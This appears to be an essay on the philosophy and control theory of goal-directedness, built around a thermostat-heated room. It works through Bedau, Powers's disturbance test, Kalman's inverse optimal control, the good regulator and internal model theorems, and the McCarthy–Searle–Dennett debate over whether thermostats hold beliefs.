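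Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out that it is unclear which variables Nagel meant, and tests several possibilities.

| What the requirement might demand | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes its length |
| Two independent restoring forces | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
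| Two restoring forces that are independent but coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
| Disturbing forces independent of restoring forces | Working goal-directed systems fail, because they keep the two in balance |
| The same, apart from any balance the system itself creates | The marble in the bowl passes |

The second and third versions would also exclude the heated room, whose loop acts only through a heater. The last version is Nagel's own revision, which he made in response to the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. Bedau objects that a bowl is part of the marble's system, just as a linkage is part of the governor's. If the bowl shatters, nothing balances a push on the marble any more, so the system created the balance.

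This argument overlooks that shattering the bowl removes the restoring force altogether, while cutting the thermostat's wire leaves a heater that can still produce any amount of heat. Nagel's requirement can therefore be read as demanding a separate source of restoring action, whose output could take any value if the source were disconnected. This reading excludes the marble and admits the thermostat. But like the reply to Taylor, it relies on a claim about a system's parts, which the behaviour of the marble and the room does not reveal, whether or not they are disturbed.

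Bedau concludes more broadly that adding complexity to a pendulum never gives it a goal. His most elaborate pendulum hangs from another pendulum, and the length of its rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This pendulum plainly has no goal, but none of his additions measures how far the bob has moved and applies a separate force to bring it back. If a camera and a motor did this, it would be much less obvious that the pendulum had no goal.

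On Bedau's view, the marble isn't goal-directed because its movements have no value. If an animal had a marble-and-bowl organ that gave it its sense of balance, the marble's movements would be good for the animal and would contribute to its goals, though the physics would be the same. A thermostat counts as goal-directed because it benefits the people in the house, or at least because somebody meant it to. Bedau's view matches ordinary judgments about marbles, but it makes goals depend on facts that don't affect behaviour. Tugby recalls Rosenblueth and Wiener's point that a weapon might pursue innocent people, contrary to its builder's intentions. If nobody benefits from that pursuit or intended it, Bedau's account seems to imply that the weapon isn't directed at its victims, even though it pursues them.

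### The missing mouse and the bowl of cream

The American philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a problem about behaviour that fails to reach its goal. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse comes out. Braithwaite's definition requires chains of events that end in the outcome, and there are none here, so the cat seems to have no goal. Taylor had made a similar complaint about people who look for things that do not exist. If we drop the requirement that the outcome occurs, the cat has too many goals, because its crouching is consistent both with chasing a mouse if one appeared and with going to a bowl of cream.

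Woodfield considered that someone in Braithwaite's position might reply that the behaviour would have reached its outcome if no obstacle had been present. This works well for the room whose heater is too weak for the cold spell, since a bigger heater would bring it close to 20 °C. But as Tugby argues, it is difficult to say what an obstacle is. Nobody can list them all, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the proposal means only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it, which is true of everything.

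Some interference also removes the goal instead of blocking it. In Tugby's example, the cat's owner offers it salmon just as the mouse appears, and the cat loses interest in the mouse. Until then, it was still waiting for a mouse. Many modern radiator thermostats similarly shut off the heating when the temperature drops suddenly, since this usually means that someone has opened a window. Such a thermostat may have been holding a room near 20 °C all day, even though it would not have restored the temperature if the window had opened.

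We can easily find a control loop's goal by opening the case and reading the set point, but then we are no longer defining goals by behaviour alone. Okasha thinks we should give up that attempt. In his view, goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world only if goal-directed processes have something inside them in common. His best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour, for example because the system compares the represented goal with its actual state and acts on the difference. If there is no such common feature, he suggests, a growing tadpole, a homing salmon and an engine may be alike only in reminding people of someone pursuing an aim. They would then have goals only in the interpretive sense.

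Okasha's candidate sounds much like a thermostat, if a set point counts as a representation. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, thinks it does and calls the thermostat "a teleological machine". Tugby doubts that such simple systems literally represent anything. He explores the idea that being goal-directed is a basic disposition, which explains what a system would do in various circumstances but is not made up of those facts. This avoids the problem about obstacles but gives no new way to decide whether a thermostat has the disposition.

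Woodfield held that the core concept of a goal involves wanting something, and that we extend it to processes with an inner state sufficiently like wanting. A thermostat's set point resembles a want because it guides action toward a state that doesn't yet exist, but unlike most wants, it has nothing to be weighed against, such as the cost of electricity. How similar the inner state must be is a matter of judgment, so this account is better at explaining why people disagree about thermostats than at resolving the disagreement.

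Larry Wright proposed a different definition in the 1970s. He held that behaviour is for the sake of an outcome if it tends to bring the outcome about and occurs because it tends to do so. A heater that comes on at 17 °C tends to bring the room to 20 °C, but whether it comes on because of that tendency depends on how we read "because". The engineer wired it that way for that reason. But if the heating element burns out, the thermostat will keep the heater switched on indefinitely, although this no longer tends to warm the room.

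### A second loop that changes the first

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had already built a machine that changed its own connections when they didn't work. *An historical essay on cybernetics*, by Asaro, describes his homeostat of 1947, which had four units that sent electric currents to one another. Each unit had a movable needle, and feedback among the units could bring the needles back to the centre after a small disturbance. Ashby called the needle positions "essential variables", meaning quantities that have to stay within limits, like an animal's body temperature. If a needle went past its limit, a switch stepped to a new position and changed how that unit responded to the currents. The settings were random, and the switches kept stepping until all the needles stayed within their limits. The four switches had 25 positions each, which gave 390,625 possible arrangements.

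We could add a second loop of this kind to the heated room. Suppose an electrician connects the heater backwards, so that it gives no heat below 20 °C and increasing heat above it. With 5 °C outside, a room that starts at 18.5 °C falls to 15 °C in about three hours and keeps cooling. The second loop is a device that checks the temperature every few hours and, if it is outside 15 to 25 °C, randomly picks one of the two ways to connect the heater. On average, the device needs two attempts to pick the right connection, which it then keeps.

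This makes the room more goal-directed by Braithwaite's measure, because the room stays warm in a wider range of circumstances, including some faults in its own wiring. It also satisfies the stronger reading of Wright's definition. The connection stays in place because it keeps the room within limits, and nobody had to know beforehand which connection would do that.

The second loop is also a small step toward goals in the instrumental sense, since the system tries different means and keeps one that works. But it tries only the means on a list that somebody else drew up, and how close its search comes to instrumental goals depends mostly on what is on that list. The homeostat could search through its 390,625 arrangements, but all it could do was change its own connections. A room heating system built the same way would not shut the window. It would not stop someone from pulling the plug either,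 because it reacts only after the temperature has left the permitted range, and by then it has no power. Asaro writes that the kind of goal-directed search the homeostat embodied became central to artificial intelligence.

### Powers's test for a controlled variable

The definitions so far don't tell an experimenter how to find out what an unfamiliar system is controlling. Wright gave the example of some freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. He argued that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, because an experimenter can change their depth with artificial lamps. He distinguished this goal from its benefit to the plankton, which he thought was a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely protection from predators.

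Powers turned this kind of experiment into a general test in 1978. The tester disturbs a quantity and compares how much it moves with how much it would move if nothing were controlling it. In one of his experiments, a person watched four bars of light moving up and down on a screen, each under its own random disturbance. A single handle moved all four, two in one direction and two in the other. The person chose one bar and held it steady. Because the handle affected every bar, its movements alone did not show which one the person had chosen.

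For each bar, Powers calculated the variance to be expected if the handle and the disturbance were unrelated, and compared it with the variance he observed. His stability factor is

S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

A value near zero means no control, and a positive value means that the behaviour makes the quantity less stable. In the simpler versions of the experiment, the controlled bar typically scored between −4 and −9, so it moved between a fifth and a tenth as much as expected. As a final check, Powers covered the chosen bar with cardboard and control disappeared, whereas covering the other bars made no difference.

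If the heater's output stayed constant, a 10 °C change in the weather would change the heated room's temperature by 10 °C. With the loop running, the temperature changes by 1 °C, which gives S = −9. Powers's calculation would also include the changes in heating, which would move the temperature by 9 °C if the weather stayed the same. The expected movement is then √(10² + 9²), or about 13.5 °C, and S is about −12.5. To check that the loop senses the temperature, we could seal the thermostat in an insulated box. The next 10 °C cold spell should then cool the room by the full 10 °C.

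The marble shows why the check on sensing is necessary. A marble in a bowl moves much less when pushed than one on a flat table, so by that comparison it would seem to be under excellent control. If the calculation includes the slope of the bowl, the marble moves exactly as expected and S is zero. The first part of the test therefore depends on where the experimenter draws the line between the system and its surroundings. The check on sensing rules out the marble wherever that line is drawn, because a marble has no sensor to cover.

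A system that passes both parts has negative feedback around the quantity in question. This gives the behavioural sense of "goal" a usable test and partly answers Scheffler, because an experimenter can disturb rival candidates separately. But an experimenter can test only the candidates that someone thinks of. In another of Powers's experiments, people kept two bars level with each other while both drifted up and down, and an experimenter who tested each bar alone could have concluded that the people were controlling nothing. The test also does not always recover the set point. On the mild day, the room stays near 18.5 °C although the dial is set to 20 °C.

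The disturbance test also gives the same result regardless of who chose the set point. Yin considers the source of the set point the chief difference between organisms and existing artificial control systems, since a thermostat's is set by its user and an organism's comes from inside it. Powers's subjects could decide where to hold the bar.

A high score is also weak evidence of what else a system would do to keep a quantity steady. In one experiment, Powers altered the handle so that it worked backwards near the middle of the screen. People jumped quickly across that region and carried on as before, although a few complained that the handle was broken. A simple simulated loop performed in the same way. The data on control did not show the differences between the people and the loop, including the people's ability to ask for a repair.

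### Guidance from a surrounding field

Since 2012 the American biologist Daniel McShea and his colleagues have argued that the source of goal-directedness lies outside the system, whereas most of these accounts place it in the system or in the loop it forms with its surroundings. On their view, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that directs it, such as the sound spreading from a ship towards a homing torpedo. *Field goals* (2022) gives the example of a sunflower whose head follows the sun and would stop turning without its rays. The field explains plasticity because it can direct the flower or the torpedo from many starting points, and it explains persistence because it is still there after something knocks the torpedo off course.

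This describes a torpedo well, since it needs the sound as much as it needs its rudder, but it is less convincing for a thermostat. If two thermostats are in the same room at 18 °C, one set to 15 °C and the other to 22 °C, only the second turns on the heating. The difference comes from their set points, which are inside them. A defender of field theory could reply that the householder who set the dials is part of the larger structure that directs the thermostats, but then "field" covers a person's preferences as well as sound and sunlight.

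In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) distinguish goal-directedness, which comes from external fields, from self-directedness. They hold that the degree of agency depends on how many fields the agent contains and how deeply they are nested. A thermostat would presumably have very little agency on this scale, though a homeostat might have slightly more.

Absent goals are harder for field theory to explain. Okasha mentions a salmon that is still trying to reach its home stream, though the stream has dried up and no longer sends out anything that could guide it. The marble is also a problem, since gravity surrounds it and returns it to the bottom of the bowl from any point on the side. *Purpose, Agency, and Field Theory*, a John Templeton Foundation grant description, acknowledges that the theory needs more work on what counts as a directing field. Until that is settled,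 it is hard to say whether the theory excludes the marble.

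## 1964 to 1976: control theory asks whether a loop optimises something and contains a model

While philosophers were looking for goals in how a system responds to disturbances, control engineers had begun to express goals as numbers. In optimal control, a designer chooses a cost function that grows with the error and with the effort of correcting it, then calculates the controller that minimises the total cost. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman reversed the procedure by starting with a given controller and asking which cost function, if any, it minimises. Engineers call this inverse optimal control. When such a cost function exists, we can describe the controller as an optimiser, and the function looks like an exact statement of its goal.

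### The cost that fits the heated room

Kalman studied linear systems and costs built from squares. A system with one variable is enough to show how the answer works. In the heated room, let x be the gap between the temperature and the value at which it settles, and u the gap between the heating and its steady rate. Then

dx/dt = ax + u

u = −kx

The number a describes what happens without control: x dies away if a is negative and grows if a is positive. The number k is the gain. The cost is the total, over all future time, of

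qx² + ru²

where q is the price of error and r, which must be positive, is the price of effort.

Suppose that the lowest possible total cost from a starting point x is px². In a short time dt the system incurs a cost of (qx² + ru²)dt, and the cost still to come changes by 2px(ax + u)dt. The best u makes the sum of these two as small as possible. Only ru² + 2pxu depends on u, and it is smallest at u = −(p/r)x, so k = p/r. With the best u the sum is zero, because whatever the system pays now it no longer has to pay later. Putting in u = −kx and p = rk gives

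q + rk² + 2rk(a − k) = 0, and so q/r = k² − 2ak

The heated room has a = −0.1 and k = 0.9, so q/r = 0.99. Its loop is therefore the best possible controller for someone who minds one degree of error about as much as extra heating of one degree per hour.

Some batches of chemicals heat themselves faster the further they are above a certain temperature. For a batch with a = 1, a cooling loop with a gain of 1.5 stabilises the temperature, since dx/dt = x − 1.5x = −0.5x. But the formula gives q/r = −0.75, so no cost function of this kind with a non-negative weight on error fits the loop. The totals for a start one degree from the steady temperature show why.

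| System | Gain | Total squared error | Total squared effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated room | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Heated room | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Heated room | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Chemical batch | 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Chemical batch | 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

In the room, a higher gain reduces error but takes more effort, so the best gain depends on how the two are weighted. In the batch, raising the gain from 1.5 to 2 reduces both, because at 1.5 the error lasts so long that the loop uses more effort in total. A gain of 1.5 therefore cannot be the best under any weighting of total error and total effort.

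Kalman's general condition concerns the "return difference". To find it, an engineer cuts the loop, feeds in an oscillating signal of size 1, and subtracts the signal that comes back. A stable loop of the kind Kalman considered is optimal for some such cost function exactly when the size of this difference is at least 1 at every frequency. For a very slow signal, the size is 10 in the heated room, the same factor by which feedback reduces the effect of the weather. In the chemical batch it is 0.5, so that loop fails the condition.

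### How much the cost reveals about a goal

A thermostat's loop can therefore be an optimiser in a precise sense, but this is weaker evidence of a goal than it sounds, partly because the function it minimises measures error from the temperature at which the room settles. That temperature changes with the weather and never matches the 20 °C on the dial. If we instead measure error from 20 °C and count all the heating, with the same ratio of 0.99, the best steady temperature is 19.85 °C, and the loop does not settle there.

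The test is also easy to pass. In the room, a is negative, so k² − 2ak is positive for every positive gain, however badly chosen. The marble in the bowl of honey passes too. If we treat the pull of the slope as its control, then a = 0 and q/r = k², so the marble minimises a cost function as it rolls to the bottom. In systems with several variables, the same controller can be optimal for more than one cost function. And if we allow cost functions that fall as error grows, even the chemical batch's loop is optimal among those that return the batch to its steady value. Later writers on AI went further and claimed that any behaviour maximises some utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes).

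The thermostat and someone who really has these preferences would respond differently to a change in the room. Suppose a window is ajar and the leak doubles, so that a = −0.2. A designer who still wanted a ratio of 0.99 would reduce the gain to about 0.81, because departures now die away faster by themselves. The thermostat keeps its gain of 0.9, which is now optimal for a ratio of 1.17. It has no stored prices from which to work out a new rule, so we have to revise the cost function that describes it whenever the room changes. The cost function is therefore a goal in the interpretive sense, but not in the instrumental sense, since the only options it compares are amounts of heating.

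### Conant and Ashby's theorem

A system that looks for new means to an end needs some way to predict their results, so it matters whether a controller has to contain a model of what it controls. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), the engineer Roger Conant and Ashby, who had built the homeostat, claimed that it does. They argued that their theorem made model-building compulsory for designers and that it proved the brain must model its environment. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

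Conant and Ashby took their framework from Sommerhoff. In it, disturbances affect both a system and its regulator, which together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby measured success by how low the entropy of the outcomes is. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. Suppose that days are mild or cold equally often, and a heater has a low and a high setting. The room is comfortable if the setting suits the day, and otherwise too hot or too cold. A regulator that always matches the setting to the day gives an entropy of zero, while one that chooses the setting by coin toss gives 1.5 bits. The measure depends only on how varied the outcomes are, so a heater that kept a room at a constant 35 °C would also score perfectly.

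The theorem assumes that each state of the system has a fixed probability, that the regulator's choice can depend directly on that state, and that all the best regulators produce the same spread of outcomes. Suppose that in some state a best regulator sometimes takes an action leading to one outcome and sometimes an action leading to another. Always choosing the action that leads to the more likely of the two outcomes would make that outcome even more likely and lower the entropy, so the regulator could not have been the best. Every action a best regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one of those actions for each state makes the regulator's action a function of the system's state.

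Conant and Ashby call this function a model. Even by that definition, the title is too strong, because a regulator that chose at random between two identical heaters could be just as good without being a function of the weather. They acknowledge such regulators but call them unnecessarily complex.

The larger problem is that a function from states to actions is barely a model. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that copied the system's state as its output would count as containing one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the function could give the same action in every state. The heated room's rule, u = 0.9(20 − T), is a function of the room's temperature, but nobody could use it to work out how fast the room cools.

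Conant and Ashby called control by error, the method of ordinary thermostats, "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since the error has to occur before the regulator can respond. Feedforward control can respond earlier. When ice-cold air blows past a cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. The outdoor thermometer's rule, u = 0.1(20 − T_out), is also a better candidate for a model, because 0.1 is the room's leak coefficient. However, the designer supplies that number, and the theorem does not require it.

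Wentworth repaired the theorem by making the regulator's task harder. The regulator receives some information and has to store what it will need before it learns which of many tasks it faces. It stores as little as it can while still choosing the best action. For example, a heating system might receive a weather forecast in the evening and learn in the morning whether to keep the bedrooms warm, protect the pipes from frost or save money. If any two different sets of probabilities for the weather would require different actions in at least one possible task, the heating system has to store them differently. Wentworth proves that what the regulator stores must then correspond exactly to the probabilities of the regulated system's states, given the information received. This deserves the name "model" much more than a function from states to actions does. But the conditions exclude the thermostat,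 which has one task and, without integral action, no memory.

### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, studied regulators that remove the error completely, even after small changes in the system's parameters. They proved that such a regulator needs feedback from the controlled variable and a model, inside the loop, of the outside signals it has to deal with. Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, extended the idea from linear equations to abstract automata. Conant and Ashby thought feedback inferior because it could never be perfect, but on Francis and Wonham's account, perfect regulation that survives changes in the system requires feedback.

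The heated room with integral action is the simplest case. Steady weather is a signal w that obeys dw/dt = 0. The controller's running total changes at a rate equal to the error, so once the error is zero, the total obeys the same equation and keeps supplying the heating the room needs. If the leak doubles on the mild day, the total climbs until it supplies 3 degrees per hour instead of 1.5, and the room returns to 20 °C, a recovery the feedforward heater cannot make.

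If the outdoor temperature instead falls by one degree every hour, the heating has to keep rising by 0.1 each hour. The running total can rise only while there is an error, and with the settings used earlier, the room stays half a degree too cold. To remove that error, the controller needs a second running total that adds up the first, because the two together can generate a steadily changing signal. For a daily cycle of warm and cold, it needs a component that oscillates with a 24-hour period.

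Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves the principle using only sets and functions. Outside events affect a feedback controller only while there is an error. During perfect regulation the controller receives no error signal, yet it must still produce exactly the output that the changing outside signal requires. It can do this only if its own states change in step with those of the signal's source. Wonham compares this to Mark Twain's training as a river pilot, in which he learned to steer by the shape of the river in his head. The proof assumes that the system settles into perfect regulation from any starting point and that different states of the outside signal affect the controller differently.

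A pilot can also use his knowledge of the river to decide whether to take another channel, whereas the thermostat can use its running total only to adjust the heating. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) argues that both this principle and Conant and Ashby's theorem define a model far too permissively. He thinks a model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and that the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour. The internal model principle still seems to me the stronger of the two results, because removing the structure it identifies, the running total, brings back the 1.5-degree shortfall. But the running total models only the pattern of the disturbance, not what other actions would do. Wonham himself describes the principle as capturing only a "primitive 'intelligence'".

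### Beliefs that an observer can attribute to a regulator

More recently, researchers have extended the good regulator theorem to every regulator by weakening the definition of a model. They have also studied which abilities would require a model in a strong sense.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, took the first approach. They start with an agent and an environment that affect each other in discrete steps, and an observer who chooses a "good set" of their joint states. For a thermostat, this might be every state in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a collection of good states that the pair never leaves once inside. They prove that an observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently with what it senses, and as always believing that its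 goal is satisfied.

A crude thermostat shows how this works. Suppose the room warms by one degree in each hour that the heater is on and cools by one degree in each hour that it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on when it reads 19 °C and off when it reads 21 °C. From then on, the room is at 19 or 20 °C whenever the heater is on at the start of an hour, and at 20 or 21 °C whenever it is off. We can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21 °C. If the first belief is true, an hour of heating will bring the room to 20 or 21 °C. The heater then stays on if the thermostat reads 20 °C and switches off if it reads 21 °C, so the new belief fits the reading in either case. The beliefs are vaguer than the reading, which Virgo and colleagues permit because an agent may forget what it doesn't need.

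The proof works the same way for any regulator. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that can accompany it while regulation is working, and calls the list a belief. The theorem is so general that it applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" that the door is in some acceptable position never changes, however complicated the door's surroundings. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the model trivial. They place a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. The crude thermostat, with two overlapping beliefs, is only a small step up from the doorstop.

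Virgo and colleagues say explicitly that the observer chooses where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and how. Another observer could choose a different good set and attribute a different goal to the same device. The choice isn't completely free, because the dynamics have to support the interpretation. A heater with its wires reversed would not keep the room between 19 and 21 °C, so it could not be interpreted as having that goal. The theorem therefore gives exact conditions for one kind of goal in the interpretive sense, but it does not measure how useful the interpretation is. It also applies to an organism that regulates its own body temperature, so it does not separate living regulators from thermostats as Jonas would have wanted. Virgo and colleagues also do not share Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers have to begin with a model.

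### What many-step goals require

Richens and colleagues took the second approach. Their agent receives a goal as an input, and the goal can have several parts, such as cleaning the kitchen and the living room in either order and then returning to a charging station. The goal's depth, n, is the number of parts that must follow one another. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and the agent can see which state it is in. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

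The theorem is that anyone who knows the agent's policy, the rule by which its actions depend on its goal and on what it has observed, can estimate every one of these probabilities, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an action works half the time, an agent that always does as well as possible on goals of depth 51 reveals that probability to within 0.1. An agent that achieves half the best possible success rate reveals it just as accurately if it can handle goals of depth 101. For very rare events, which an imperfect agent may never have had to learn about, the error can be large relative to the probability.

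The proof gives a method for extracting the probabilities. Suppose we want to know how often a robot's grip on a cup succeeds. We ask the robot to try it 100 times, and tell it that it can meet its goal by succeeding either at most r times or more than r times. Its actions show which it is pursuing. If the grip works 30% of the time, a perfect agent aims for "more than r" while r is small and switches to "at most r" when r reaches about 30. We can therefore work out the probability from the switching point, without looking inside the robot.

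Richens and colleagues tested a simplified method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. Still, the average error of the recovered model was low, and it shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, although an environment with 20 states is much simpler than a house.

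The result from Richens and colleagues complements Kalman's. They recover the system from a policy and known goals, whereas Kalman looked for the goal given a controller and a known system. Machine-learning researchers call the search for the goal inverse reinforcement learning. Richens and colleagues note that it can identify a goal fully only from behaviour in several environments, which is why doubling the leak was informative about the thermostat.

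They also prove a second theorem, about agents that optimise only the next step. Each goal for such an agent is a state that has to come about immediately after its first action. Even if the agent is optimal for all these goals, its policy need not reveal anything about the probabilities. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, and that can be the same action whether it works 90% of the time or 20%, so it does not need a world model.

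A thermostat is much closer to this agent than to the cleaning robot. Someone can give it different goals by turning the dial, but each goal, such as eventually reaching 22 °C, has a depth of one. The first theorem guarantees nothing at that depth, because n − 1 is zero. The loop responds to the present error, and the same rule works in rooms that leak heat in many different ways.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers still use "world model" in many different senses, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean an approximation of the probabilities of what each action will lead to. Their proof covers only environments that the agent can observe fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this restriction.

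A planner can use a model of this kind to pursue any well-defined objective, not only the tasks that produced it. If a household robot's environment includes windows, spare heaters and people who switch the robot off, the robot needs information about what leads to each of them to be competent at enough long tasks there. A system with goals in the instrumental sense would need such information to find new means. But the theorem establishes only that the information can be recovered from the policy, and Richens and colleagues stress that it does not establish that the agent uses the information to plan.

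## 1976 to 1993: whether a thermostat has beliefs and desires

Taylor's definition of purpose left open whether a thermostat could have beliefs or desires. By the 1970s the question mattered in practice, because people who maintained large programs often found it easier to reason about a program by attributing beliefs to it than by working from its code.

### Three beliefs and one goal

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979), the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, proposed rules for ascribing beliefs to machines. He held that an ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought that ascribing beliefs to a simple thermostat was legitimate but not much use, since engineers understand thermostats well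 without it. He chose the example partly to provoke people who regarded such talk as sloppy.

His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting and off when it is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat alone. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it believes.

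To stop such ascriptions from being arbitrary, McCarthy judges a whole set of beliefs at once. The set should be consistent, new beliefs should come from observation or follow from old ones, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two sets explain the behaviour equally well, the smaller is better, so a stone gets no beliefs. The thermostat's three beliefs meet these criteria. A car is more complicated than a thermostat, but McCarthy notes in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that it is hard to find beliefs or goals that fit a car.

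The best argument for ascribing beliefs to thermostats is that it helps people find faults. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. Neither thermostat was mistaken; a controller was trying to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck.

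McCarthy also correctly observed that the beliefs stay the same across thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways. But "it turns on the heat when the room is too cold" covers the same devices without mentioning beliefs. Talking about beliefs is a convenient way to describe a single loop, but we can also describe it briefly without them.

### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the Berkeley philosopher Searle (1980) quoted McCarthy's claim about thermostats as a sign that something had gone wrong in AI. He was attacking "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. Searle argued that a theory of mind has to explain how things with minds differ from things without them. A theory fails to explain this difference if it attributes beliefs to the "hunk of metal on the wall", and to most of the other machines in the room, in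 the same sense as to our spouses and children. He thought we speak of what a thermostat perceives only because tools extend our own purposes. This is close to Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and having one.

Searle admits that he asserts the point about thermostats without arguing for it, though he does say that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. But a dog's beliefs are probably never dogmatic, and he is willing to ascribe mental states to dogs. He gives two reasons for doing so: we can't make sense of a dog's behaviour otherwise, and dogs are made of similar stuff to ourselves. These reasons give him a better argument, because neither applies to a thermostat.

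McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant that telephones and light switches have beliefs. He argued that we should ascribe beliefs only where that is the best way to express what somebody knows about a system. For instance, an adult might tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to count no objects or one object, but the system would be worse without 0 and 1.

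The reply shows that minds would not be everywhere. However, it makes whether a thermostat has beliefs depend on who is describing it, since belief may be the best way to express what a child knows about the thermostat but not what an engineer knows. Searle wanted the difference between systems with minds and systems without them to lie in the systems themselves, because otherwise anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

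### Three ways to predict a system

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) tried to satisfy both demands. He argued that belief is an objective matter, but that we can detect it only by using a certain method of prediction and seeing how well it works. He compared this method with two others.

In the physical stance, we predict what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. For the heated room, we would calculate from the heat leaking through the walls and the output of the heater. In the design stance, we ignore how the system is built and assume that it will work as designed. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven can predict that it will ring at seven without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. If the clock is broken or filled with liquid helium, this prediction fails and we have to return to the physical stance.

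The third method is the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player can predict that a computer won't take her knight if doing so would mean losing a rook, although she could never work through its circuits or program. Even when this method doesn't single out one move, it narrows the many legal moves in a typical position to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

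The stance also works on a thermostat, which we can expect to turn off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. Dennett claimed that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He recognised that this might count too many things as believers. The lectern in front of him, for example, could be treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. This would correctly predict that the lectern stays where it is.

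He answers that we learn nothing new about the lectern from the stance, because we already knew it would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The thermostat does better on this test, because a visitor who expects an open window to bring on the heater could be wrong. But an engineer who has the equations gains no more from talking about the thermostat's desires than we do from talking about the lectern's.

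### What the Martians would miss

The engineer's position raises a problem for Dennett's whole account. Dennett credits this problem to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians were such good physicists that they could predict all our movements particle by particle. If a thermostat lacks beliefs because engineers can predict its behavior without attributing beliefs to it, then we would lack beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

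Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have missed that all those movements are ways of ordering the shares.

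In another of his examples, a Martian and a human compete at prediction. They hear Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone and learn that someone is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and stopping for wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating the car's every turn and near-collision. The human's success with so little information looks like magic to him.

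Dennett holds that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it works is an objective fact. Predictions that assume a thermostat wants 20 °C will come true even if the householder refuses to say that it wants anything. Sometimes two sets of beliefs fit a person equally well, for example when he seems to be deceiving himself. That equal fit is also an objective fact, even though there may be no fact about which set he has.

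This is a good defence of beliefs in people, but it is weaker for the thermostat. The share orders have no short physical description in common, while everything the loop in the heated room does follows from one equation, u = 0.9(20 − T). An engineer who never mentions the thermostat's beliefs therefore doesn't miss a pattern, as the Martians do with people. The thermostat is still a minimal kind of believer under Dennett's definition, because predictions that treat it as one come true.

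### The thermostat that buys its own fuel

Dennett himself calls the simple thermostat a "degenerate" case. He first grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but then takes most of that back because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. He leaves it only the belief that something is too much one way or the other, and that a certain action will change it. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different equipment.

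If T is the depth of a leaking tank in centimetres instead of the temperature of a room, and u is the inflow of water, the controller from the heated room still computes 0.9(20 − T), and nothing inside it is different. Its state when the sensor reads 18 is about temperature only because somebody has attached the controller to a thermometer and a heater.

Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat step by step:

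- An eye lets it notice when the people in the room are huddled and shivering.
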